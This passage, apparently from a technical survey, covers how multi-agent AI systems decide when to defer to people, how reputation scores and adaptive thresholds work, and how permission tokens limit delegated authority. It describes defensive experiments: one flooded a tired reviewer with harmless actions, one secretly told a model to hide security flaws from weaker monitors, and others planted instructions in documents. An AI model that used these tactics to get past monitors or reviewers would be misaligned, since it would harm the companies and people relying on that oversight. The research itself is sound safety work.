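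A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, estimate the expert's accuracy separately, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail badly when the classifier is too simple to handle every kind of case. The result may be a compromise between two kinds of case that does poorly on both, even though the expert could have handled all of one kind. Training both parts together fits the classifier to the cases where the expert is weak.

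### Choosing among several experts

An orchestrator usually has several agents and people to choose from. The best rule is then to find the expert most likely to be right on the case, and defer to that expert if they are at least as likely to be right as the classifier's own best answer. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) lets each expert have its own cost for each case, which can combine a fixed price with a penalty for errors, much like *c* + *pL*.

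Their main result addresses a weakness in the earlier proof of consistency, which assumes a model that can represent any rule. Real models are more limited, and training never reaches the exact minimum. Mao and colleagues prove that when a model's surrogate loss is close to the lowest possible for its type, its real loss is also close to the lowest possible for that type. Under suitable conditions, for *n* experts and the common logistic form of the loss, the gap in real loss is at most √2 × (*n* + 1) times the square root of the gap in surrogate loss, so for the same surrogate gap, this limit is five times as large with nine experts as with one.

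In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that adding experts can make performance worse, which looser guarantees alone don't prove. They trained an image classifier that could defer to simulated dog experts, each best at recognising a different set of five breeds. Every added expert made the group more accurate, yet the trained system became less accurate as the group grew. This happens because the standard surrogate adds up a reward for every expert who was right. For an ordinary refund claim with one expert who is right 85% of the time, the correct answer gets 51% of the weight and "defer" gets 46%. With ten such experts, the correct answer gets 10.0% and each expert gets 8.9%. The correct answer still leads, but by so little that a model trained on limited data can easily miss it.

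Liu and colleagues fix this by rewarding deferral to only one expert per training case, the one the model currently scores highest among those who gave the right answer. They prove that the new loss is still consistent. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) goes further and stops answers and experts from competing for the same total.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also study a case closer to an orchestrator's, in which the agents already exist and only the router needs training. If an error-free router of the chosen type exists, minimising their surrogates finds one, which earlier surrogates for several experts did not guarantee. The proof for existing agents needs extra assumptions when there are more than two experts.

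All of this work requires past cases with known correct answers and a record of what every expert would have said. A company rarely has such data for its agents because it normally gives each task to only one of them. Researchers get the missing answers by running every model on the same benchmark tasks, and they use the results to test trained routers.

### Estimating trust from a record

Without such data, a company can still count an agent's past successes and failures. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) designed a score for online traders that researchers now apply to AI agents. After *r* good results and *s* bad ones, the score is (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2). An agent with seven good results and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8, and an agent with no record scores 0.5. The formula comes from treating every success rate as equally likely at the start and updating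 on each result. This gives a probability for each range of success rates, known as a beta distribution, and the score is the distribution's average.

The width of that range matters as much as the average. An agent with one success and one failure scores 0.5, and so does an agent with a hundred of each, although the company knows much more about the second. A perfect record can also mislead. After 300 runs without a failure, the score is 99.7%, which suggests a failure rate of about 0.3%, but an agent that really fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of achieving the same record (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The statistical "rule of three" is that after *n* runs with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a payment agent fails less than once in a thousand tasks would therefore take about 3,000 runs without a failure.

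Old results also lose their value as an agent changes. Jøsang and Ismail multiply past evidence by a "forgetting factor" whenever a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a result from ten rounds ago counts about a third as much as a new one. This helps the score follow a change in behaviour, but it also limits how much evidence can accumulate. At 0.9, the total weight of all results can't exceed 10, so even a perfect agent can't score above 11/12, or about 92%, and the score no longer distinguishes an agent that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 5%.

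*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses a version of this score with language-model agents that negotiate repeatedly, and its scores likewise stay between 1/12 and 11/12. The language model only counts public events, such as another agent keeping or breaking its word, and ordinary code calculates the score. This prevents the model from adjusting the score to fit its impression of the other agent.

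Jøsang and Ismail add together the evidence from several observers of the same agent, which is valid only if their reports are independent. Ten copies of one language model might all approve the same bad answer for the same reason, and adding their reports would count one mistake ten times. *MiniRep* (2026), a reputation method for groups of models that debate a question, therefore limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model.

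### Small tasks and large ones

The beta score assumes that an agent has one fixed success rate for every task, so a thousand correct $20 refunds give it a score of 99.9% for a $5,000 claim too. A large claim may involve contracts, several shipments or a customer who has prepared false documents, so the agent could fail at it even if it has never failed at a small one.

A good record can also be part of a fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. An AI agent could produce the same pattern without planning to, if an attacker doesn't interfere with its small payments and saves a planted instruction for a large one.

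Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If one $5,000 claim counts as one full result, a thousand $20 refunds count as four, and the score falls from 99.9% to 83%. This is more cautious, but it still assumes that enough small successes are evidence about a large task. They may be no evidence at all if the two require different skills, or if someone is waiting for a large payment to exploit.

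A company could instead keep a separate score for each skill, in line with the separate credentials that Tomašev and colleagues propose. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) argues that a single score wastes the value of specialists, because the agent with the best overall record may not be the best at a given task. However, separate scores need much more data. An agent with 300 results spread evenly over ten skills has only 30 for each, and even 30 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 10%. To reduce this problem, the paper studies letting evidence about one skill count partly towards another. It finds that this allows "reputation laundering", in which an agent earns trust on an easy skill and uses it to get work that requires a harder one.

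### A reviewer's limited attention

The models so far assign a fixed penalty to asking a person and let the person's accuracy vary only with the case, if at all. But a person who reviews hundreds of requests a day may read each one less carefully. Suppose agents attempt 10 harmful actions in a day. One policy sends 20 actions to a reviewer, including 8 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of those 8, which stops 7.2. Another policy sends 500 actions, including all 10 harmful ones, but the reviewer is tired and catches only half of the harmful ones, which stops 5. To match the first policy, the reviewer would have to catch 72% of the harmful actions among the 500.

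Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A language model scores the risk of each action, and those above a chosen score go to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer makes no errors up to a set number of reviews, after which accuracy falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the safest policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72% of the actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was escalated.

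Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The specific rates transfer even less well, because Turan labeled two thirds of the actions in the set as dangerous. In ordinary work, where nearly all actions are harmless, the best rate would probably be far lower. The simulation does show that sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe if the person's accuracy falls steeply enough with workload. Experiments with people who check agents give some evidence of how steeply accuracy falls.

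The same simulation shows how an attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by sending many harmless actions before a malicious one. Under a cautious policy that escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action got past the reviewer 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that escalated 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had sent about 100. With around 250 harmless actions, the attack worked as often against the second policy as it ever did against the first, so escalating less forced the attacker to send more harmless actions but did not prevent the attack.

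*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds workload to learning to defer. Its system uses both the current case and how much work the person has already done to learn when to defer, while keeping the person's total workload between a lower and an upper limit. The same case might go to a person in the morning but not in the late afternoon.

When a reviewer can answer only a limited number of questions, the system should send those whose answers could change the decision. These are not always about the riskiest actions, because software can block an action that is almost certainly harmful without asking anyone. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves a version of this for a statistical problem in which AI reports are plentiful and human answers are scarce. In that problem, people should follow up on the AI's reports in order of how much information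 their answers would add.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several agents that send questions to the same person. Each answer delays every other agent in the queue, so the paper recommends charging each question for the attention it uses. In the expected-cost model, this would raise the price of asking the person above 60 cents at busy times, and the agents would ask only about more serious cases. The paper also warns against judging agents by how often they ask, because an agent that can keep working and withdraw a question once it finds the answer may ask more often while using less of the person's time.

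### A threshold that adjusts itself

Every threshold so far depends on error rates that someone has to estimate beforehand. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids this by adjusting the threshold after each action. At every step, the agent has several possible actions, each scored for usefulness, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing or asking a person. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also scores each action. For each action, the system adds up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the fallback, multiplies the total by a number *λ* (lambda), and subtracts the result from the usefulness score. It then picks the action with the highest remainder. A higher *λ* makes the agent choose the fallback more often.

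After each action the system observes a loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not. It then adds *η* × (loss − *α*) to *λ*, where *α* is the share of harmful actions the company is willing to accept and *η* sets the size of the steps. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.3, a harmful action raises *λ* by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out the increase from one harmful action, so *λ* has no net change when 5% of actions are harmful.

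The guarantee comes from a limit on how high *λ* can rise. Above some level, which Overman and Bayati write as *λ̄*, the agent always chooses the fallback, so no more harm occurs and *λ* stops rising. Since harmful actions in excess of the target push *λ* up, a ceiling on *λ* is also a ceiling on the excess. If *λ* starts at *λ*₀, the share of harmful actions after *n* steps is at most

*α* + ((*λ̄* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1) / *n*.

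If *λ* starts at 0 and the ceiling is 3, the second term is 11/*n*. The bound is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of cases, including one an adversary has chosen.

The proof depends on three main assumptions. First, the fallback must never cause harm. If the fallback is to ask a person, that person must never approve a harmful action, however many requests arrive. Turan assumes the opposite. Second, the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. If they score a harmful action the same as doing nothing, no value of *λ* will prevent that action. Third, after each action, the system must learn whether that action caused harm. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee weakens only gradually if this information is late or contains random errors that average to zero.

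The test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough solution, always written without such instructions, served as the fallback. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution, each seeing only a few of the project's files. The system chose a flawed solution 5.0% of the time when the target rate was 5%, and 9.7% of the time when it was 10%. Always choosing the most thorough solution gave a rate of 55%.

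Improving safety greatly reduced useful work. With a 5% target, the method solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12.0% for always using the fallback and 29.0% for always using the most thorough solution. Safety reduced performance much less in a text-based game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, the agent scored about as well as an unrestricted one, while its violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%. With a 5% target, the violation rate was 6.2% over 100 steps, which the bound allows for a run that short.

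In the software test, the system learned immediately and with certainty whether its chosen solution contained a planted flaw. A company would have to find the flaw itself, perhaps months later. Overman and Bayati also note that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, since it controls a long-run rate and learns from harm only after it has happened. The rate also doesn't indicate which actions will be harmful. A long run of good behaviour lowers *λ*, so an agent could behave well on 19 small payments and cause harm on a large one, much as the eBay sellers planned to, and still meet a 5% target.

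### Error rates that are unknown or changing

Each calculation above depends on error rates that the company can only estimate. Suppose agent B's 4% comes from 4 failures in 100 test runs. At 95% confidence, its true error rate could be from about 1% to 10%. If it is 1%, B is worth its extra price over A once an error costs more than 44 cents. If it is 10%, B errs as often as A and is never worth the extra price. More runs would narrow the range, as long as the operator keeps the same model.

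The rates can also change in response to the rule. Once dishonest customers learn that a person reviews every refund above $100, more of them will ask for $95, and the payment agent's error rate just below the limit will rise. Data from before the limit would not show this. A forgetting factor or a self-adjusting threshold can adapt to such a change, but only from the failures that the company discovers.

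If a false claim leads to a payment and nobody notices, the company's records show a correct refund, so the beta score goes up and *λ* goes down. These errors don't average out to zero, so Overman and Bayati's allowance for random errors doesn't cover them. If the company discovers only half of its harmful payments, a system that holds the recorded rate at 5% allows a true rate of 10%, and 300 runs without a recorded failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 2% instead of 1%.

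## Formal models of limited authority passed between agents

The limits calculated so far apply to one agent at a time. When that agent hands part of its job to another, the company also needs to know that the second agent gets no more authority than the first had, and that nobody can use an agent to do something they aren't authorized to do themselves. Computer scientists worked on both problems long before language models.

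### Hardy's confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named the kind of mistake the payment agent makes when it refunds $95 because of a planted "verified". The paper's example, which Hardy calls nearly true, comes from Tymshare, a company that rented time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, could write a debugging report to any file the user named. It also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and had the company's permission to write them in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When one user named the billing file for the debugging report, the operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found that it could, and let it overwrite the records.

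The compiler's code had been correct until it received the extra permission. Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to state which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

The payment agent is in a similar position. Its authority comes from the company, but the details of each request come from a customer through two other agents. Suppose someone emails to request a $95 refund on order 8812 to a card other than the one used for the purchase. If the payment software checks only whether the payment agent may refund $95, it will send the money to the wrong card.

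### Access lists and permission tokens

The payment software in this example uses an access list, which records who may do what. Hardy's alternative is a token that identifies one particular thing and authorizes its holder to use it. Security researchers call this a capability, but "permission token" is clearer because "capability" also means skill. Tymshare's compiler would have held a token for the statistics file, and the user would have supplied another for the debugging report. A user with no token for the billing file could not have made the compiler overwrite it.

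In the refund system, the order software could create a token when a customer opens a claim while logged in. The token would allow a refund of up to $95 on order 8812, to the card used for the purchase. The payment agent would have no authority of its own and would need this token to issue the refund, so an email naming a different card could not redirect the money. The agent should hold only the token for its current claim, because an agent holding twenty could be tricked into presenting the wrong one.

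*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that access lists and permission tokens are fundamentally different, rather than two ways of writing down the same permissions. It also formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to the integrity of information flow, which roughly means that untrusted data cannot influence trusted results. The refund token does not meet that standard. It fixes the order, the card and the maximum, but whether the company pays still depends on the customer's account of a broken vase.

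### The attenuation rule

Whichever design a company uses, it needs a rule for what an agent may pass on. The attenuation rule is

authority of the sub-agent ⊆ authority of the giver ∩ authority the task needs,

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "the overlap of". Suppose the orchestrator may read orders and refund up to $100, and it delegates a task that requires refunding $60 and emailing the customer. The sub-agent may get the $60 refund. It can't get the email permission, because the orchestrator doesn't have it, and it shouldn't get access to orders, because the task doesn't need it. If every agent in a chain follows the rule, the last one holds no more than any of those before it.

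Software can enforce exactly the rule that an agent must not pass on more authority than it has, by comparing the permissions it grants with those it holds. Limiting the grant to what the task needs requires judgement. An orchestrator misled by a planted instruction may judge this badly, but the software still prevents it from granting permissions it doesn't have.

### Macaroons

In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) showed how to enforce the first half without contacting the issuer at each handover. A macaroon is a token that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a single signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with both can compute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key.

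The payment service keeps a secret key *K*. To issue a macaroon, it picks a random identifier *N* and computes a first signature, *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *N*). To restrict the macaroon, its holder writes a caveat, signs it using the current signature as the key, and passes on the caveats with the new signature but not the old one. The table shows one macaroon through three handovers.

| Handover | Caveat added | Signature passed on |
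|---|---|---|
| Payment service to orchestrator | amount ≤ $100 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "amount ≤ $100") |
| Orchestrator to payment agent | recipient = card for order 8812 | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "recipient = card for order 8812") |
| Payment agent to helper | time < 14:10 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 14:10") |

The helper sends its request with *N*, the three caveats and *s*₃. The payment service recomputes the chain of signatures starting from *K*, checks that it ends in *s*₃, and tests each caveat against the request. An $80 refund to the right card at 14:05 passes. A refund of $120 fails, and so does one at 14:15 or to another card.

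If the helper deletes the expiry time, it needs *s*₂, the signature for the shorter list, and it can't recover *s*₂ from *s*₃. If it changes "$100" to "$500", the recomputed signature no longer matches. It can add a caveat such as "amount ≤ $500", but the service requires every caveat to hold, so the limit stays at $100. The payment agent still has *s*₂ and can keep paying after 14:10, because the expiry applies only to the helper's copy.

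The amount caveat limits each payment, not the total. Until 14:10, the helper could repeatedly refund $80 to the same card unless the payment service records that it has already refunded the order. A macaroon also works for anyone who obtains a copy, like a login cookie in a web browser. A caveat can reduce this risk by requiring requests to come from a particular network address.

A caveat can also require fresh proof from a third party, such as a fraud-checking service. The company could build the "ask first" tier into the token by requiring proof that a manager has approved the payment. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines what makes such tokens secure.

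Tomašev and colleagues suggest adapting macaroons, or a similar design called Biscuits, into Delegation Capability Tokens for AI agents. The token would wrap a resource's credentials in caveats, and each agent in a chain could add more. In their example, the token gives access to a Google Drive server, but only to read one project folder. They present the design as an illustration of what future protocols could include. Macaroons remain a niche technology, and Madden's (2024) slides on combining them with the login standard OAuth list the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them.

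### OAuth, MCP and A2A

Most agents get access through OAuth 2.0, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. The user approves a list of permissions, called scopes. An authorization server then gives the app a token that grants those permissions for a limited time, without revealing the user's password to the app.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that OAuth suits fixed services better than agents. Scopes have to list actions in advance, but an agent may come up with one that nobody listed. A token's contents stay the same when circumstances change. OAuth also represents a single delegation from a user to an application, so a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. Scopes are often coarse too. A "make refunds" scope covers both $5 and $5,000 refunds, and a user who approves it on Monday has approved any refund the agent decides to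 make on Tuesday, if the token is still valid.

Two extensions help with parts of this. Token exchange, from 2020, lets an agent trade its token at the authorization server for one that may have a narrower scope or work at a different service. The new token can name the person, the agent now acting for them, and any earlier agents in the chain, but the standard doesn't allow a service to use the earlier agents in deciding whether to grant access. The authorization server's policy determines whether the new token is narrower, whereas a macaroon's structure guarantees that it never gets wider. Rich Authorization Requests, from 2023, replace a one-word scope with structured details, so a user can approve one payment of $60 to a named account.

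The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects agents to outside tools and data. It uses OAuth 2.1, which, according to Ibrahim and Li, handles delegation and scopes the same way as OAuth 2.0. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) lists the 28 July 2026 revision of MCP as current in September. Under that revision, an agent receives a short-lived token that works at only one MCP server, so a token for the order database won't work at the payment service, even if someone steals it.

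According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also requires an agent's software to check which authorization server has answered it, when the answer names one, and reinforces the rule against reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. These changes make it harder to trick an agent into dealing with an impostor, but they do not narrow the agent's authority when it delegates. Tomašev and colleagues had objected that MCP gave a caller full use of a tool, had no built-in way to restrict the caller to reading, for example, and did not support long chains of delegation. A company also can't assume that an MCP connection has any of these protections, because the protocol's May 2026 draft made authorization optional.

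The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different vendors find and message each other. Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills and how callers should log in, and the agent's operator decides what those callers may do. Tomašev and colleagues found that A2A was designed more for coordination than for defence against hostile agents, and that its messages have no standard place for a chain of signatures. A payment agent could therefore know which agent sent a request but have no proof of who authorised it.

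### Six types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li propose treating delegation like a contract whose terms the software checks every time an agent acts. They distinguish six types, shown here with examples from the refund company.

| Type | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the giver may do | The agent acts as the finance manager |
| Scoped | Some of the giver's actions or resources | Refunds, but no payments to suppliers |
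| Conditional | Action only while a condition holds | Refunds only from the company's network |
| Depth-bounded | Passing authority on at most *K* times | With *K* = 1, the payment agent may use a helper, but the helper may not |
| Temporal | Action only during a set period | Refunds until 14:10 |
| Group | Action only with several people's approval | Two of three managers must agree |

The types can be combined, as the macaroon combined scope and time. Full delegation is the riskiest because an agent that makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction can then do so with all of the manager's permissions.

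A token's terms are mostly fixed when it is issued. Ibrahim and Li instead keep a live graph of who has delegated to whom. When an agent asks to open a document, the software looks for a person who may open it, a chain of valid delegations from that person to the agent, and an active session (a running instance of the agent) in the part of the organisation the document belongs to. They prove that, under stated conditions on the organisation's existing rules, an agent gets access only if all three exist, and that adding agents doesn't change people's own access. In their tests on synthetic data, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds.

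This theorem guarantees less than attenuation does, because it limits an agent to what some person may do rather than to what the agent directly above it holds. Ibrahim and Li let rule writers define which scopes are narrower than others, and only sketch how to implement depth limits and group approval.

A second gap is that the three conditions do not require the agent's session to belong to the person whose permission it uses. Suppose Alice and Bob, who work in the same department, both delegate to one agent. The agent could open Alice's private document while working for Bob, and the theorem would still hold. This is the problem Hardy described, in which the compiler used authority from one source while acting for another. A company could prevent this by running a separate agent identity for each user.

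### An algebra of restrictions

A policy often comes from several places at once. The company has rules, a team adds its own, and each agent has a configuration. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define a way to combine them. Leaving out two of its seven parts, a policy consists of a set of tools *T*, a set of data Θ, a budget *B*, a flag *h* for whether a person must approve, and a set *E* of records the agent must keep. Combining two policies gives

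(*T*₁ ∩ *T*₂, Θ₁ ∩ Θ₂, min(*B*₁, *B*₂), *h*₁ or *h*₂, *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂).

The combined policy allows only the tools and data that both original policies allow, uses the smaller budget, requires approval if either policy does, and keeps every record that either requires. The same formula applies when one agent calls another, so an agent can't escape an approval requirement by delegating to an agent that has none.

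Tripathi and colleagues prove three main results. First, a combined policy is never looser than either of the two policies that went into it. Second, it is the loosest policy with that property, so combining policies adds no restrictions of its own. Third, the checking software allows an action if and only if it meets both the written policy and a set risk limit. The proofs are short because they follow almost directly from the definitions. In practice, a company can use the results as a specification to test its software against.

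If the only rule is to take the smaller budget at each handover, several helpers can each spend the full $100 that a payment agent has left. Tripathi and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the amounts reserved for all the helpers plus whatever the agent keeps for itself must not exceed what it has left. Each helper's budget then comes out of the agent's remaining money. The software has to reserve these amounts one at a time, so that two helpers can't claim the same dollar.

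Under the rule for tools, an agent can delegate only the tools it has, so an orchestrator without the payment tool can't ask a payment agent to pay. In the macaroon example, the orchestrator likewise had to hold refund authority to pass it on. The company could instead let the payment agent use its own authority for anyone who asks. This keeps the payment tool away from agents that read untrusted text, but makes a confused deputy possible again.

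### Revoking authority during a task

A company may need to withdraw authority while an agent is still using it, for instance after noticing a run of suspicious refunds. Birgisson and colleagues list four approaches. A service can issue credentials that expire quickly, require recent proof that a credential is still valid, check credentials against a central record of cancelled ones, or split authority among several credentials that the holder must collect afresh.

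Short token lifetimes are the simplest way to revoke authority, but an agent can keep acting until its token expires. If a token lasts ten minutes and an agent makes a payment every five seconds, it could make up to 120 more payments after the company decides to stop it. A one-minute token cuts this to 12 but has to be renewed ten times as often. Checking a central record before each payment would prevent most of these payments, but the company must decide what happens when the record is unavailable. Blocking every payment is safer, but it would also stop all legitimate refunds during an outage.

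Withdrawing an agent's authority should also withdraw any authority it delegated. With macaroons, the payment service can discard the secret key behind an identifier, which disables every macaroon derived from that key, including the orchestrator's. To cut off only the helper, the payment agent would have had to add a caveat requiring fresh proof from a revocation service. In Ibrahim and Li's graph, removing a delegation disconnects everything that depended on it, so the next check fails. But an agent keeps its access if another valid chain reaches it, so an administrator who cancels Alice's delegation may find the agent still working under Bob's.

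None of these methods undoes what the agent has already done. If it has marked an order "refunded" but not yet sent the money, revoking its access leaves a false record and an unpaid customer. One solution is to leave the agent, or a separate clean-up process, just enough authority to restore the record. Tripathi and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that run out of budget. Before each step, the software checks that enough money will remain to save a usable draft or checkpoint. With a $10 budget and a $1 cost for saving, exploratory work has to stop once $9 is spent.

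### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

All of these guarantees concern what an agent can reach. When the helper refunds $80 to the right card at 14:05, the signature matches and every caveat holds, even if the customer's vase was never broken. Tripathi and colleagues express this limit as an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(the facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts).

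Their algebra addresses only the second term of the inequality. If the software applies the policy perfectly but 2% of actions rest on wrong facts, such as a false "verified", up to 2% of actions could still be unsafe and allowed. "Unsafe" here means contrary to the written policy, so the inequality does not cover a refund that the policy permits but the company would not have wanted.

An example from Ibrahim and Li shows how false information can pass along a chain of delegation even when each agent's permissions are properly restricted. Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent permission to read a design document and may give another permission to change code. The document contains a planted instruction to push the code to production. The reading agent can't do this, and Ibrahim and Li point out that reading the document can't cause the push unless someone separately delegates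 access to the code. But the planning agent uses the reading agent's summary to decide what to delegate. If the summary leads it to treat the push as part of the job, it can authorize the coding agent, and every link in the chain back to Alice will be valid.

Actions that are each permitted can also add up to harm, as the fifty $95 refunds did. A shared budget can prevent this kind of overspending, but it can't prevent information leaks. For example, an agent with permission to read customer files can send a customer's address to an agent with permission to email outsiders, which can then email the address to an outsider, even though neither agent has given the other any authority. To stop the leak, the software would have to track the address as it passes between agents. Some of the experimental systems that researchers have tested under attack do this.

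## Benchmark experiments on assigning tasks to models and agents

A company that uses permission tokens to limit what agents can reach still has to decide which agent gets each job. Researchers can run every candidate on the same benchmark tasks and then calculate how any method of assignment would have scored. Most benchmark experiments assign work by capability and price, and they test either how to choose one model for a task or how to organise several agents into a team.

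### Routers and cascades

A router picks a model before any model has answered, and that model's answer is final. It typically turns the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares that list with example requests or past results, and sends the request to the model likely to do best for the price.

In a cascade, a cheap model tries first, and a scoring program or another model rates its answer. If the score is high enough, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, a more expensive model tries. According to *RLCascadeRouter* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) learns both the order of the models and when to accept an answer.

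Suppose agent A costs 1 cent per claim and agent B costs 5 cents, as before, and a fifth of refund claims are too hard for A. A perfect router would spend an average of 1.8 cents per claim. A perfect cascade would spend 2 cents, because it also pays for A's failed attempts, plus the cost of judging. But the cascade can judge an actual answer, while the router has to predict from the request alone whether A will succeed. Other experiments address how well AI judges assess answers.

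A cascade also requires the first attempt to be harmless. If A has already paid the wrong refund, passing the claim to B will not recover the money. A company that uses a cascade for actions should therefore have A draft a decision and hold the payment until the check is complete.

### Four routers on four benchmarks

Kumar and Saminathan (2026), in *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, tested four open-source routers on 290 tasks. RouterBench supplied 60 questions, BFCL 30 tasks that require calling a software function correctly, tau2-bench 100 simulated customer-service sessions for a shop, and WebArena 100 web-browsing tasks. The routers could choose a cheap model (GPT-5.4 nano), a mid-tier one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) or a strong one (Claude Opus 4.8).

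The researchers ran all three models three times on every task, except on RouterBench, which comes with recorded results. They then scored each router by looking up the outcomes for the models it had picked. All routers were scored on the same set of outcomes, so none could gain an advantage over another from a lucky run of the same model. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | RouterBench | BFCL | tau2-bench | WebArena |
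|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurelio Semantic Router | 68.3 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 22.0 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 40.0 | 77.2 | 73.0 | 15.0 |
| LiteLLM Router | 30.0 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| RouteLLM | 30.0 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| Always the cheap model | 30.0 | 83.3 | 54.3 | 11.0 |
| Always the middle model | 68.3 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 22.0 |
| Always the strong model | 80.0 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| Best model for each task, in hindsight | 91.7 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 27.7 |

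On RouterBench, BFCL and WebArena, using the best single model for every task matched or beat every router. On tau2-bench, Aurelio's router beat the middle model by 0.3 percentage points, a difference that came from a single task. The best single model was the strong one on RouterBench and the cheap one on BFCL, while the middle and strong models tied on WebArena, so a company would have to test the models on its own work to know which to use.

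Three of the routers did little routing. LiteLLM's router does not read the request, because its main purpose is to manage costs and outages. RouteLLM scores each request, but none scored high enough to go to the strong model. Aurelio's router compares requests with example phrases and uses a default model when nothing matches. Kumar and Saminathan supplied only three phrases per model and made the middle model the default. That model handled between 65% and 100% of requests, depending on the benchmark, so Aurelio's good results come mostly from a lucky choice of default.

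Only vLLM's router varied its choices substantially. To find out whether it was sending the right tasks to each model, the researchers compared it with random assignment in the same proportions. On WebArena, the router sent 66% of tasks to the cheap model and 34% to the middle one, and solved 15.0%, while random assignment would solve 14.7% on average. The router did 1.0 points better than random on RouterBench, 1.9 better on tau2-bench and 5.2 worse on BFCL, but chance could explain all three differences. There were too few tasks to rule out a three-point benefit on any benchmark, and a five-point benefit could be ruled out only on WebArena.

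Changing a router's settings did not necessarily make it more selective. Lowering RouteLLM's threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 switched all 60 RouterBench questions from the cheap model to the strong one, and success rose from 30% to 80%.

The best fixed choice of model depends on the value of a correct result, as in the expected-cost formula. With the four benchmarks weighted equally and a nominal fee for using a router, the cheap model was best when a success was worth less than $0.46, the middle one between $0.46 and $3.29, and the strong one above that. No router was best at any value in this setup, but in four of the six ways of counting costs and benchmarks that the researchers tried, Aurelio's router was best over part of the range, by very small margins.

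The researchers also found that when part of vLLM's software was unreachable, its router accepted its configuration but sent every request to the same model. An average score could hide this failure, which they corrected before the runs reported here. A company can detect the same fault by tracking the share of requests each model receives.

These results are for particular configurations and may not show the best each router can do. For example, RouteLLM's threshold had not been calibrated for this pair of models. Kumar and Saminathan also calculated how an ideal cascade would perform if it always knew whether an answer was correct, but they did not test a realistic one that inspects the first answer. The ideal cascade solved 91.7%, 87.8%, 92.7% and 29.0% of the tasks on the four benchmarks, using 1.3 to 2.6 model calls per task. No real judge is that accurate, but the ideal cascade beat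 the strong model by almost 12 points on RouterBench, so a good judge could improve results considerably there.

### A router trained on the same kind of work

Huang and colleagues combined the two mechanisms. At each step after the first answer, their system can return the current answer or call any model it has not yet used, up to three calls in total. It learns by trial and error, with a reward based on

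*U* = *α* × quality + (1 − *α*) × (1 − cost / maximum cost),

where quality runs from 0 to 1 and *α* sets how much quality matters relative to cost. Each call earns the change it makes to *U*. With *α* at 0.5, a call that raises quality by 0.3 and uses a fifth of the maximum cost changes *U* by 0.15 − 0.10, or 0.05, so it is worth making.

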